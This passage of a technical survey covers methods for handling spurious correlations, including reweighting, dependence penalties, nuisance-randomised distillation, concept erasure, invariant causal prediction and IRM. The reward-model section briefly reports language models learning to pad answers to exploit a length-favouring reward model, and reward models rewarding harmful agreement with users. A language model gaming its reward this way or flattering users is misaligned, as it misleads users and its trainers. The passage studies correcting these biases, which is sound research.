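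The method needs a group label for every training case and enough cases in each group to estimate that group's loss. If the recorded targets in one group are partly random, that group will have the highest loss whatever the model does, and training will concentrate on it and neglect groups where the model could still improve.

### Penalising dependence

None of these methods directly requires the model's output to be independent of N. A penalty does, by changing the objective to

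Risk(f) + λ · (dependence between R and N),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. To impose conditional independence, the builders measure the dependence separately for each value of Y. The causal structure determines which version they need.

One way to measure dependence is to train a second network, called an adversary, to predict N from R. Training alternates between the adversary and the main network, which learns to predict Y while making N harder for the adversary to predict. Zhao and Gordon used this method on the Adult data. An adversary's failure doesn't prove that R contains no information about N, because a larger or better-trained network might still predict N from R. Training can also oscillate without converging.

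Another measure, the maximum mean discrepancy or MMD, needs no second network. It uses a kernel k, a function that scores how similar two representations are, such as k(r, s) = exp(−‖r − s‖² / 2σ²). For an N with values 0 and 1,

MMD² = E[k(R₀, R₀′)] + E[k(R₁, R₁′)] − 2E[k(R₀, R₁)],

where R₀ and R₀′ come from two random cases with N = 0, and R₁ and R₁′ from two with N = 1. This compares the similarity within each group with the similarity between groups. With the kernel above, it is zero only if R has the same distribution in both. In practice the result depends on σ. If σ is very large, the measure mostly detects differences between the groups' averages, and if it is very small, hardly any two cases look similar and the estimate is mostly noise.

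The builders also need enough cases of each kind in every training batch. If N agrees with Y 95% of the time, a batch of 100 contains about five cases where they disagree, split between the two values of Y. If λ is too large, the model can also end up giving the same output for every input, as in the MNLI experiment.

### Nuisance-randomised distillation

When the nuisance is a feature such as the border of a photograph, there are no groups to balance or compare, because hardly any two images have the same border. Puli and colleagues developed nuisance-randomised distillation for such cases. They assume the family of distributions introduced earlier, P(Y) · P(N | Y) · P(X | N, Y), in which only P(N | Y) varies. The method needs a single training dataset with N recorded, but the finished model doesn't need N.

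The first step is to approximate the nuisance-randomised distribution,

P⊥(X, Y, N) = P(Y) · P(N) · P(X | N, Y),

in which N and Y are independent but the input depends on them as before. If the task were to tell cows from penguins, each animal would be equally likely to appear on grass or on snow. The weights are again P(y)/P(y | n), but a network now has to estimate P(y | n), for instance by predicting the animal from the border. A network that had memorised its training cases would give every recorded target a probability of 1. All cases with the same target would then get the same weight, and the correlation would remain. Puli and colleagues therefore use cross-fitting, so that each case's weight comes from a network that wasn't trained on it. Alternatively, builders can train a generative model to produce new inputs for random combinations of Y and N.

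Balancing is sufficient if each feature depends on Y or on N but not on both. Puli and colleagues show how it can fail otherwise with an example in which both features mix the two:

Y ~ Normal(0, 1), N ~ Normal(aY, 0.5),

X₁ ~ Normal(Y − N, 1.5), X₂ ~ Normal(Y + N, 0.5).

The second number in each bracket is a variance. The parameter *a* determines the relationship between N and Y, and its value is 1 in training but may be −1 later.

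The best model for the training data predicts Y as 0.10X₁ + 0.41X₂. Its mean squared error is 0.18, compared with 1 for always guessing the average. (The paper's appendix gets 0.20 instead of 0.18 because it treats the noise in the two features as independent, although both noise terms contain N.) When a changes to −1, the model's error rises to 0.78. N cancels out of the sum X₁ + X₂, which equals 2Y plus noise, so the best prediction from the sum has an error of 0.33 whatever the value of a.

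A model that uses both features and is trained on balanced data predicts 0.30X₁ + 0.38X₂. The unequal weights leave some of N in the prediction. The table gives each model's squared error and, in brackets, its log-likelihood gain in bits per case over a model that ignores the input and predicts from the overall distribution of Y.

| Model | a = 1 (training) | a = −1 | a = −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both features, training data | 0.18 (+1.24) | 0.78 (−1.17) | 4.25 (−15.1) |
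| Both features, balanced data | 0.26 (+0.95) | 0.37 (+0.70) | 0.76 (−0.18) |
| Sum of the features | 0.33 (+0.79) | 0.33 (+0.79) | 0.33 (+0.79) |

At a = −1, the first model still has a lower squared error than guessing the average, but its log-likelihood is worse because its probabilities imply an error of only 0.18. Balancing helps a lot but fails when the reversed link is strong enough. A high X₂ can come from a high Y or a high N, and the balanced model weighs these possibilities as if N were unrelated to Y, which is true only when a = 0.

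Knowing N would therefore improve the balanced model's predictions. Puli and colleagues require a representation R such that, in the balanced distribution, N adds no information about Y once R is known (Y ⊥ N | R). They call such a representation uncorrelating. The sum of the features satisfies this condition, but the two features together don't.

### What the condition guarantees

Puli and colleagues prove that a predictor built on an uncorrelating representation never has a lower expected log-likelihood than predicting from label frequencies alone, whatever the link between N and Y. Because N adds nothing once R is known, the predicted probability is the same with or without N, and by Bayes' rule

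P⊥(y | r) = P⊥(y | r, n) = P(y) · P(r | y, n) / P⊥(r | n).

No term on the right-hand side changes within the family. The gain in log-likelihood over using P(y) alone is the logarithm of P(r | y, n) / P⊥(r | n). Averaged over cases with the same Y and N, this gain is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative. A new relationship between N and Y changes only how common each combination of their values is, so the overall average gain can't be negative either.

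The guarantee assumes that the share of each target value stays the same, although builders can reweight the data if they know the new shares. The guarantee also doesn't extend to accuracy. Suppose Y and N are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and R consists of N and a mark on the image. The mark appears in 40% of cases in which N equals Y and 10% of those in which it doesn't. In balanced data, where N equals Y half the time, the best rule is to guess N if the mark is present and the opposite of N if it is absent. If N later matches Y almost always, this rule is right only about 40% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. Its average log loss is 0.92 bits, which is still better than the 1 bit from giving each value equal probability.

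Many representations may be uncorrelating, including useless ones. Puli and colleagues prove that if one of them makes all the others redundant, then any uncorrelating representation with as much information about Y as that one in the balanced data predicts Y at least as well as any other uncorrelating representation, whatever the link between N and Y. The method's second step, distillation, therefore aims to find an uncorrelating representation that predicts Y as well as possible on the balanced data.

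Penalising violations of Y ⊥ N | R directly can leave training stuck. In the Gaussian example, X₂ − X₁ equals 2N plus noise. It contains no information about Y in the balanced data, so it satisfies the condition trivially, and small changes to it can cost more in penalty than they gain in prediction. Puli and colleagues therefore use a stricter penalty and maximise

E[log p(Y | R)] − λ · I((Y, R); N),

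with both terms computed on the balanced data. The penalty is zero only when Y and R are jointly independent of N, which rules out X₂ − X₁. They estimate it with a critic, a network that tries to distinguish real combinations of Y, R and N from combinations with N shuffled.

Because Y and N are independent in the balanced data, joint independence is equivalent to R ⊥ N | Y, the conditional independence that equalized odds requires of predictions. By Makar and D'Amour's argument, the model's accuracy then doesn't depend on how N and Y are linked, so the failure in the example with the mark can't occur.

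The stricter condition, joint independence, can discard useful information, as another example from Puli and colleagues shows. The input reveals which of two equally common settings a case comes from, and includes a reading that matches Y 90% of the time in one setting and 50% in the other. The best model for the balanced data uses the reading only in the first setting and is 70% accurate. Its predictions depend on the setting but are uncorrelating. Joint independence would require R to be equally informative about Y in both settings. Since the reading contains no information about Y in the second setting, R could contain none in the first either, and accuracy would fall to 50%. Counterfactual invariance has the same drawback, because invariant representations satisfy joint independence in this family, as Puli and colleagues prove.

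### Results on birds and chest X-rays

Puli and colleagues divided the Waterbirds images differently from Sagawa and colleagues, with 90% of each kind of bird on its usual background in training and only 10% in the test. The recorded nuisance was a 14-pixel border around the image, which is much easier to obtain than an outline of the bird.

The X-ray experiment combined images from two datasets, MIMIC and CheXpert. In training, 90% of the pneumonia cases came from MIMIC and 90% of the healthy ones from CheXpert, and the test set reversed this. The nuisance was again the image border, which shows no lung tissue but contains traces of how the hospital took the image. In both experiments half the cases had each label, so guessing would be 50% accurate. The figures are averages over ten runs.

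| Data | Model | Accuracy, link as in training | Accuracy, link reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Ordinary training | 91% | 66% |
| Waterbirds | Distillation with reweighting | 85% | 83% |
| Chest X-rays | Ordinary training | 89% | 37% |
| Chest X-rays | Distillation with reweighting | 75% | 61% |
| Chest X-rays | Distillation with generated images | 70% | 41% |

On Waterbirds, the method lowered accuracy by six points when the link between bird and background was the same in the test data as in training, and raised it by seventeen points when the link was reversed. A network trained on images with no such link reached 90% on the same test, so the method did not recover all of the achievable accuracy.

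The X-ray result is weaker. Accuracy fell by 14 points from one column to the other, but it would have stayed about the same if the representation had been independent of the source dataset among patients with the same diagnosis. The border probably doesn't capture everything that distinguishes the two sources. The images were also only 32 pixels wide, and Puli and colleagues say the accuracy is too low for clinical use.

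Cropping out the border didn't work. Ordinary networks trained on the cropped images were 65% accurate on the reversed Waterbirds data and 39% on the reversed X-rays, because the centre of the image also contains information about the nuisance. The border is useful as a record of the nuisance because the method can use it to correct for related traces elsewhere in the image.

The method depends on how well its parts work. On Waterbirds, classifiers trained on generated images did no better than chance on real ones, perhaps because the generator had only about 3,500 training images. When the researchers raised λ from 1 to 5, some runs ended close to 50% accuracy. They recommend the largest λ for which training remains stable across repeated runs.

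### Erasing a direction from a finished representation

Sometimes the builders have only the output of a network that they can't retrain. *LEACE* (2023) describes a way to edit such a representation with a single formula. Among all R′ that are linear functions of R plus a constant, it finds the one that minimises

E‖R′ − R‖² subject to Cov(R′, N) = 0.

For a yes-or-no nuisance, the solution is

R′ = R − c · [cᵀΣ⁻¹(R − μ)] / [cᵀΣ⁻¹c],

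where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of R, and c lists the covariance of each coordinate with N. Apart from a constant, the first bracket is the best linear prediction of N from R. The formula subtracts just enough of it, in the direction c, to remove the covariance.

Zero covariance means that the average representation is the same for both values of N. *LEACE* proves that this is exactly the condition under which no linear classifier can predict N better than a constant guess, under any convex loss. The method needs examples with N recorded, but it doesn't need target labels or gradient-based training. The guarantee covers the data used to fit the formula and doesn't extend to nonlinear models.

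In one test, erasing gender from BERT's representations of short biographies lowered accuracy at predicting the person's profession from 79.3% to 77.3%. It also lowered a measure of the difference in true positive rates between men and women from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier to the edited representations raised accuracy to 78.1% but also raised the measure to 0.158.

In the running example, let R consist of the two bits C and N, whose covariance is 0.3. Erasing N removes the second coordinate and turns the first into C − 0.3N, which has no covariance with N but still depends on it. Its value is ±0.7 when the bits agree and ±1.3 when they don't, so a nonlinear model can recover both bits exactly. A linear model, however, makes its most extreme predictions when the bits disagree, which is when C is least reliable in the training data. The best linear prediction from C − 0.3N explains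 only 11% of the variance of Y, compared with 25% for C alone.

He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that this conflict arises whenever a yes-or-no target Y and a yes-or-no nuisance N are associated. An erased representation that still predicts Y linearly must also contain linear information about N among cases with the same Y. If the average linear score differs by s between the two values of Y in each group, the groups can have equal overall averages only if their average scores at the same Y differ by D · s, against the direction of the association. Here D is again the difference between the groups' rates of Y = 1. In the running example, D is 0.6 and s is 1, and the −0.3N term produces the required shift of 0.6.

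Their alternative removes only the covariance between R and N within each target value. In the running example, it keeps C and replaces the second coordinate with 0.3C, so a linear model can use C in full. Fitting it requires cases with both Y and N recorded, but applying it to new cases requires neither.

He and colleagues tested both versions on 85 pairs of attributes in the CelebA photographs and on hospital X-rays, where the target was a collapsed lung and the nuisance was a chest tube. About 88% of images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without one. After ordinary erasure, the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. Conditional erasure recovered most of the accuracy that linear models had lost and kept the remaining information about the tube within a margin the researchers had set in advance. They were concerned with privacy,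 but conditional independence is also useful when correlations change.

Erasure also makes predictions worse if the task depends on the erased information. *LEACE* erased part-of-speech information, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from every layer of the language model LLaMA 7B. The model's log loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, whereas erasing the same number of random directions left it unchanged.

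### Removing length from a reward model

Reward models often favour long responses, and language models trained with them may learn to pad their answers. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tried to correct this in five finished reward models. They took school maths problems and produced two correct answers to each, one averaging 171 words and a wordier version averaging 477. They subtracted the average internal representation of the shorter answers from that of the longer ones, scaled the result to a direction p of length one, and removed that direction from every new representation h:

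h′ = h − (pᵀh)p.

This makes the averages of the two kinds of answer equal, so it has the same linear guarantee as LEACE on those answers. Both answers in each pair are correct, so the direction shouldn't include differences between right and wrong answers, which makes the method similar to conditional erasure.

Average accuracy on RewardBench2, a benchmark that checks whether a reward model ranks preferred responses above rejected ones, was 70.1% before the removal and 69.3% after it. A statistical test ruled out a loss of five points or more, but five points is a generous margin because the five best models on the benchmark were only about that far apart.

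In the oldest model, removing the direction reduced the rank correlation between length and reward on RewardBench2 from 0.61 to 0.07. Several newer models had the opposite fault on the maths problems, where they sometimes scored a shorter wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length and seem to have overcorrected. Removing the direction reduced this fault too. When the reward models chose the best of 64 answers to new maths problems, the average accuracy of the chosen answers rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%.

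Length is close to purely spurious in the maths test, because the researchers lengthened answers without changing whether they were correct, but it probably isn't in general. A longer response to an open question may include an example or a warning that the reader values, and an instruction to be brief would remove it. Veitch and colleagues would place such content in the mixed part of the input. Fein and colleagues cite earlier work that also rejects a purely spurious correlation as the explanation for length bias, and acknowledge that the trade-off between length and correctness is harder to measure in open-ended writing.

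Other attempts to remove length bias show which comparisons gain or lose accuracy. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), the correction lowered accuracy on pairs in which people preferred the longer response and raised it on pairs in which they preferred the shorter one. The average effect therefore depends on the mix of pairs, so a small loss on one benchmark could be a gain on another. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports better performance on a benchmark with several difficulty levels, and describes its method as favouring robustness on hard comparisons over easy ones. Wang and colleagues found that stronger penalties, whether marginal or conditional, led reward models to rank shorter responses higher, which is an improvement only if the longer responses were no better.

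Fein and colleagues found clearer signs of lost information when they removed other traits. In one test they erased the directions for stated confidence, such as "confidence: high". For the model whose preferred confidence level had best tracked correctness, the correlation between the two fell from 0.35 to 0.13. Removing only half of each direction left the correlation unchanged. Agreement with the user was even harder to remove. A reward model should favour agreement when the user is right and disagreement when the user is wrong. No linear correction they tried reduced harmful agreement without also reducing helpful agreement or causing some other loss.

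## Finding stable features when the nuisance is not recorded

Model builders often have no record of the nuisance and may not even know what it is, but they may know which hospital, camera or year each case came from. If a feature's relation to the target differs between these environments, they have reason to expect that relation to differ in a new environment too.

In the running example, suppose that N agrees with Y 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in another, while C agrees with Y 75% of the time in both. Comparing the environments shows that N's relation to Y varies and C's doesn't, even though nobody has labelled either as a nuisance. In the merged data, N agrees with Y 85% of the time and looks like the better predictor. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that researchers usually shuffle their data, which destroys the information needed for this comparison. For instance, the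 MNIST digits came from different writers under different conditions, and the dataset's creators mixed them to make the training and test sets alike.

### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this comparison into an algorithm. They assume that the input is a list of features, that some of these are the direct causes of Y, and that the causes produce Y in the same way in every environment. Everything else may change. The algorithm has three steps:

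1. For each subset of the features, including the empty one, test whether Y has the same relation to that subset in every environment.
2. Set aside the subsets that fail.
3. Return the features that appear in every remaining subset.

A quick version of the test fits one linear regression to all the data and checks whether its errors have the same mean and variance in each environment.

If each test has at most a 5% chance of rejecting a subset whose relation to Y is stable, then with probability at least 95%, every feature the algorithm returns is a direct cause. The set of true causes passes its test with that probability, and when it does, any feature shared by all the passing subsets must belong to it. The number of subsets doesn't matter, because the argument relies on only the test of the true causes.

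The guarantee doesn't cover missed causes, and the algorithm may return nothing at all. That happens in the running example.

| Subset | First environment | Second environment | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Y is +1 in 50% of cases | 50% | Yes |
| C | Y equals C in 75% | 75% | Yes |
| N | Y equals N in 80% | 90% | No |
| C and N | When they agree, Y equals both in 92% | 96% | No |

The empty subset passes because Y is +1 equally often in both environments, and the empty subset shares no feature with the subset that contains C. Now suppose C causes Y and C is +1 in 70% of the second environment's cases. Y is then +1 in 60% of those cases, so the empty subset fails and the algorithm returns C.

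It also returns nothing if there is only one environment, or if two subsets that share no features both pass, which can happen when the data contain two copies of C. With enough data, adding an environment can increase the number of features returned but not reduce it, as long as nothing in the new environment acts on Y directly.

Peters and colleagues prove that some kinds of change are enough to identify all the causes of Y in linear Gaussian models. One is shifting each feature separately, in its own environment. Another is adding a single environment in which the noise in all the features changes by random amounts. Shifting only the effects of Y rules them out as causes but doesn't help find the real ones.

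The simulations covered 100 kinds of linear model, with 1,000 datasets for each. The algorithm kept the rate of false selections below 5%, as designed, while every competing method exceeded 40% for some kinds of model. But it was the best at finding the exact set of causes for only 23 of the 100 kinds, compared with 54 for a method that exploits non-Gaussian noise.

The search takes a lot of computation because 20 features have about a million subsets and 40 have about a trillion. Builders can reduce this by limiting the size of the subsets or by first discarding features that don't help a regression on the merged data.

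Someone who wants a predictor rather than a reliable list of causes might prefer the most predictive subset that passes. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (2026) does roughly this, and would select C in the table. The risk is that this approach will include a nuisance whose relation to Y happens not to vary in training, because adding it to the causes improves prediction and the larger subset still passes. Taking the intersection of the passing subsets would leave the nuisance out. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) gives small examples in which two subsets pass with two environments, and adding a third environment rules one out.

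Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, proves that, under two conditions on the environments, the stable subsets are exactly those that contain all the direct causes of Y and none of its effects, so the smallest stable subset is the set of direct causes. The first version of the running example doesn't meet these conditions, because the empty subset is stable there.

### Invariant risk minimisation

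A search over subsets doesn't help with photographs, because no single pixel is the nuisance. Arjovsky and colleagues instead learn a representation R whose relation to the target is stable. Their method, invariant risk minimisation or IRM, chooses R and a predictor w to achieve

min over R and w of Σₑ Riskₑ(w(R(X))),

subject to w having the lowest risk of any predictor from R in every training environment e. The problem has two levels because checking the constraint for a given R means finding the best predictor in each environment. A representation of the background fails if the best way to use the background differs between environments. An R that discards everything may satisfy the constraint, but its risk is high.

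IRM requires only the best prediction to stay the same across environments, whereas invariant causal prediction also requires the errors to have the same distribution. In an example from Arjovsky and colleagues, X₁ causes Y, Y causes X₂, and the noise in Y has variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. A regression on both features gives X₂ a weight of 0.91 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second, while a regression on X₁ alone gives it a weight of 1 in both. IRM can therefore accept X₁, but invariant causal prediction would reject it because the errors are more spread out in the second environment.

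The two-level problem is too hard to solve directly for a neural network, so in practice Arjovsky and colleagues minimise

Σₑ [Riskₑ(f) + λ · (slope of Riskₑ(w · f) at w = 1)²],

where f is the whole model and w is now just a number that multiplies its output. If a slightly larger or smaller multiplier would lower the risk in some environment, the slope there isn't zero and the model pays a penalty. In the running example with squared loss, the predictor f = bN has zero slope at b = 0.6 in the first environment and at b = 0.8 in the second, so any nonzero b incurs a penalty. The predictor f = 0.5C has zero slope in both.

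Arjovsky and colleagues tested this on Colored MNIST. The colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment.

| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible using shape alone | 75% | 75% |

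Without any labels for colour, IRM lost 17 points of accuracy in training and gained 50 in the test. Its test accuracy was within about six points of the model that couldn't see colour. Arjovsky and colleagues note that matching the representation's distribution across environments within each label could in principle work equally well here, because the mix of digits is the same in every environment.

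The practical penalty is weaker than the original constraint because it measures only whether rescaling the output would reduce the error. Kamath and colleagues show that it can therefore miss the stable feature even in two-bit problems, and that it is very sensitive to sampling error. For example, suppose C agrees with Y 90% of the time. The predictor 0.625C + 0.33N then has zero penalty whatever the correlation between N and Y. Its squared error is 0.30 and 0.24 in the two training environments, compared with 0.36 for the best predictor from C alone, so it scores better on the objective. If N later agrees with Y only 10% of the time, the predictor's error rises to 0.76.

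### How many environments are enough

Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, in a linear setting, a relation is stable in all environments if it is stable across enough training environments and those environments are sufficiently varied. For a representation with r independent dimensions and an input with d dimensions, they require more than d − r + d/r environments. With d = 100 and r = 10, that is more than 100 environments. They consider this requirement pessimistic because two environments were often enough in their experiments.

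Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, found a sharper threshold for classification. In their model, each feature is Gaussian with a mean that depends on the target. The means of the core features are the same in every environment, while those of the nuisance features differ. Suppose the input is a linear mixture of these features and each environment provides unlimited data. If there are more environments than nuisance features, the best solution to the IRM problem uses only the core features. If there are equally many or fewer, it uses the nuisance features, except in degenerate cases.

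Unstable features can combine into one that looks stable. Suppose the brightness of an X-ray predicts the diagnosis in one hospital, and the position of a marker predicts it equally well in another. Neither relation is stable, but the sum of the two features is equally predictive in both hospitals. A model that uses C and this sum satisfies IRM's constraint and has a lower risk than one that uses C alone. In a third hospital, where brightness predicts the opposite diagnosis, the sum is misleading. If the training data had included that hospital, no combination of the two features would have been equally predictive everywhere.

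Rosenfeld and colleagues also prove that, with too few environments, a predictor built only from nuisance features can satisfy the constraint and have a lower training error than the best predictor built from the core features, provided the nuisance features are informative enough. Colored MNIST is an easy case by this count because it has two training environments and colour is essentially a single nuisance feature.

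If the input can be a nonlinear function of the features, adding environments may not help unless they cover the range of situations in which the model will be used. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor by drawing a ball around the average nuisance features for each target value in each training environment. The predictor uses only the core features inside these balls, which contain almost all the training data, and works like an ordinary model outside them.

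With 1,000 nuisance features and balls whose radius is about a fifth larger than the typical distance from the average, fewer than one training case in 30 trillion falls outside the balls, so the penalty is practically zero. In a new environment far enough from the training ones, almost every case falls outside. If the nuisance correlations also reverse strongly enough, the error rate can exceed 97%.

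The theorem shows that the IRM penalty can't rule out such a predictor. It doesn't show that training would find one, and the construction is contrived. Still, Rosenfeld and colleagues extend the result to several alternatives to IRM.

Stronger assumptions about how environments arise can greatly reduce the number of environments needed. *Beyond identifiability* (2026) studies inputs generated by d hidden causal features and shows that, when each environment involves interventions on several features, a number of environments proportional to log d is enough to recover them. *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026) shows that two environments besides the original one can identify the whole causal graph when the graph has no cycles, each variable's noise can be recovered from the data, and the causal mechanisms stay fixed. These results are consistent with those of Rosenfeld and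 colleagues, who place almost no restriction on how the nuisance features change.

### When nobody has separated the environments

Several methods try to infer the environments from a single merged dataset. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that this is impossible without further assumptions or information. In their example, two features agree with the target 75% and 85% of the time in the merged data. In one case, the first feature is stable and the second agrees 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. In the other case, the second feature is stable and the first agrees 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other. The merged data are identical in both cases, so no algorithm can identify the stable feature from them alone.

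To show this in practice, Lin and colleagues made a version of Colored MNIST in which colour is stable and shape is the nuisance. The EIIL method infers environments from the mistakes of an ordinary model.

| Method | Test accuracy, shape stable | Test accuracy, colour stable |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM, given the environments | 66.4% | 84.7% |

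EIIL succeeds in the first case because it is designed to treat the feature an ordinary model relies on most as unstable. In the second case, that is the feature it should keep.

What can help is an auxiliary variable Z that carries information about the environment, such as the time or place of each photograph. Lin and colleagues' method learns to split the cases by Z so as to make the model's features look as unstable as possible, while the model learns features that remain stable under that split. For the selection of features from a list, they prove that two conditions on Z are sufficient and, under mild assumptions, necessary:

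- Once the core features are known, no way of splitting the cases by Z gives further information about Y.
- For each nuisance feature, some way of splitting by Z changes its relation to Y.

The evidence for the second condition can be weak. Suppose the environments are two time periods, and colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. Once the colour is known, also knowing the period reduces uncertainty about the label by only 0.014 bits.

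The first condition rules out any Z that directly causes Y or results from it. Splitting the cases by Y itself would make even a core feature look unstable. A milder violation can also matter. Lin and colleagues trained models to classify land cover in satellite images from outside Africa and tested them on images from Africa. Accuracy was 58.3% with ordinary training, 66.1% with location as Z, and 62.5% with climate as Z. They attribute the smaller gain with climate to the information it contains about land cover.

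In another experiment, the target was whether a celebrity was smiling, and gender was the unrecorded nuisance. Ordinary training was 47.6% accurate in the worst test environment. Using one other attribute of the person as Z made no difference, but using seven, including youth and eyeglasses, raised accuracy to 67.3%. IRM reached 75.0% with environments defined by gender.

### How different the environments need to be

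In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) treat how much environments differ as a separate quantity from how many there are. In their main setting, the data are Gaussian and the input has d dimensions. The core features occupy a k-dimensional subspace, and the nuisance features occupy the other d − k dimensions. The task is to find the core subspace.

They measure how differently the environments disturb the nuisance with a separation parameter γ:

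γ² = E[max over j of (range across environments of Eₑ[Nⱼ | C])²].

γ measures how much the expected value of each nuisance feature Nⱼ, given the core features, varies between environments. It uses the feature that varies most and averages over cases. In the running example, the expected value of N given C is 0.3C when N agrees with Y 80% of the time and 0.4C when it agrees 90% of the time, so γ is 0.1. If the second environment had 20% agreement, γ would be 0.6.

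Much of the theory concerns environments that differ only in how strongly the target affects each nuisance feature. If those effects are the same in every environment, no amount of data can identify the core subspace. A large γ doesn't guarantee that it can be identified, because the variation may come from one feature while the others never change. Zhou and colleagues prove that, apart from degenerate cases, the subspace is identifiable if the differences between environments span all d − k nuisance dimensions. That requires at least d − k + 1 environments, which matches the threshold of Rosenfeld and colleagues. Fewer can be enough if the nuisance varies in a simpler way.

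When the environments are diverse enough, the lowest achievable squared error in locating the subspace is proportional to

k(d − k) / (n|E|),

where n is the number of cases per environment and |E| the number of environments. The numerator is the number of values needed to specify a k-dimensional subspace, and the denominator is the total number of cases. This is the usual rate for a well-behaved estimation problem, and Zhou and colleagues assume much of the good behaviour, including that the loss of stability grows steadily as a candidate subspace moves away from the true one.

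The amount of data needed depends strongly on γ. The critical number of cases per environment is

n* ∝ k(d − k) / (|E|γ²).

When n is below n*/2, no method can keep the error small in every such problem. When n is above 2n*, some method achieves an error proportional to k(d − k)/(n|E|γ²). This result assumes that the environments vary enough in every nuisance direction, not just the one corresponding to γ.

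The total number of cases needed, n* times the number of environments, depends on γ but not on |E|. Once there are enough environments to cover the nuisance directions, spreading the same cases over more environments doesn't help unless the new ones differ more. Doubling γ reduces the data needed by a factor of four. If the Gaussian formula carried over to the running example, replacing the environment with 90% agreement with one with 20% agreement would reduce the data needed by a factor of about 36.

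### Identifiable but out of reach

Even with enough data, the only known way to find the stable features may be to try every possibility. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (2025) proves that deciding whether two environments have any non-trivial invariant solution is NP-hard, even when all relations are linear. No polynomial-time algorithm can therefore solve every case unless P = NP, though typical cases might still be easy.

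Zhou and colleagues address randomly generated cases, but their result depends on an unproved assumption. They start with data in which Y depends on a long list of features only through one hidden direction, a weighted sum in which most of the weights are zero. To every case in environment e they add one nuisance feature,

W = μₑY + noise,

where μₑ differs between environments. The hidden direction is then the only stable direction that also predicts Y well. An exhaustive search can find it with a number of samples that grows only polynomially, but the search takes exponential time. Any polynomial-time algorithm that found it even approximately would also solve the original problem of finding the hidden direction. Two environments are enough for the construction.

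The assumption is that some family of these hidden-direction problems has all of the following properties:

- A computer can quickly generate samples without knowing the direction.
- The direction predicts Y clearly better than any other sparse direction, and a polynomial number of samples is enough to score the candidates.
- Finding the direction approximately would solve an underlying random problem that no polynomial-time algorithm solves with constant probability.

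Zhou and colleagues motivate this assumption with the planted clique problem, in which the task is to find a hidden group of mutually connected points in a random network. Many researchers believe that problem is hard, but its hardness would not imply the assumption. Some similar problems are easy. For instance, if the covariance between each feature and Y is proportional to the feature's hidden weight, one can find the direction by estimating those covariances.

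The nuisance in this construction is also easy to spot, because its covariance with Y differs between environments. Finding the predictive direction among the remaining features is the hard part, and it would be hard even without W. The theorem therefore shows that an invariant-learning problem can contain a hard search problem. It gives no reason to think removing a nuisance is usually hard, and Zhou and colleagues say it doesn't describe typical datasets. They list conditions that make the search easier, such as when the nuisance features' correlations with Y visibly change between environments but the core features' correlations don't.

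Their simulations show a gap of this kind at a small scale. In one set, the best polynomial-time method needed up to 27 times as many samples as exhaustive search to reach the same accuracy. In another, raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of core features correctly selected from 20% to 100%. The standard simulation had 16 nuisance features but only four environments, too few to meet the theorem's condition that the environments vary in every nuisance direction. These results therefore illustrate the theory but test it only weakly.

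The evidence from photographs is harder to interpret. On Waterbirds, IRM's worst-group accuracy rose from 74% in the "low diversity" setting to 86% in the "high diversity" setting. But the researchers created the second setting by removing the bias that the environments shared, which also made the nuisance less useful for predicting the training labels. Worst-group accuracy with ordinary training rose even more, from 68% to 84%.

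### Checking the environments before blaming the algorithm

When an invariant method fails, the builders should first check how they divided the data. Random subsets of one dataset have the same distribution, so comparing them can't show which features are stable. Peters and colleagues show that their guarantee still holds when the data is split by a variable that Y doesn't affect, such as one recorded before Y. Splitting by Y or one of its effects can make core features look unstable. Core features can also look unstable if people assign the target differently across subsets, for example if two hospitals define pneumonia differently. This is one possible explanation when no representation or subset of features looks stable.

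The next check is whether the environments differ in a useful way. Zhou and colleagues suggest training an ordinary model and taking the features from its second-to-last layer. For each feature, the builders compute its correlation with Y in every environment and subtract the lowest value from the highest. The median of these ranges is a rough substitute for γ. It was 0.12 in the low-diversity version of Colored MNIST and 0.45 in the high-diversity version. For the two Waterbirds settings, it was 0.22 and 0.42. If the median is small, they recommend collecting data from more varied environments before collecting more from similar ones.

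The median range can be close to zero even when the nuisance changes a lot if fewer than half of the features carry the nuisance, so builders should look at the whole list of ranges. Sampling error can also make the median too large. With four environments of 100 cases each, a feature unrelated to Y would have a range of about 0.2 by chance. Builders can estimate how much of the range is noise by shuffling the environment labels and repeating the calculation.

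They should also compare the number of environments with the number of ways the nuisance might vary. Two hospitals may be enough to expose a single marker on the X-rays, but not a mixture of differences in equipment, patients and image processing. If the environments seem varied enough, the formula for n* gives a rough idea of what more data would achieve. The formula leaves out an unknown constant, so they can use it to compare two plans for collecting data, but not to judge whether a particular sample is large enough.

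It makes sense to suspect the search only after that. Zhou and colleagues suggest running more thorough searches on the same data. If accuracy keeps rising as computation increases, the data contain stable features that the faster method misses.

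## Bounding the error when the correlation changes

No amount of training data can show that a stable feature will stay stable in the next environment, so any bound on the error there must assume something about how that environment may differ from the training environments. In *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015) doubt that anyone can prove a nontrivial result without such an assumption.

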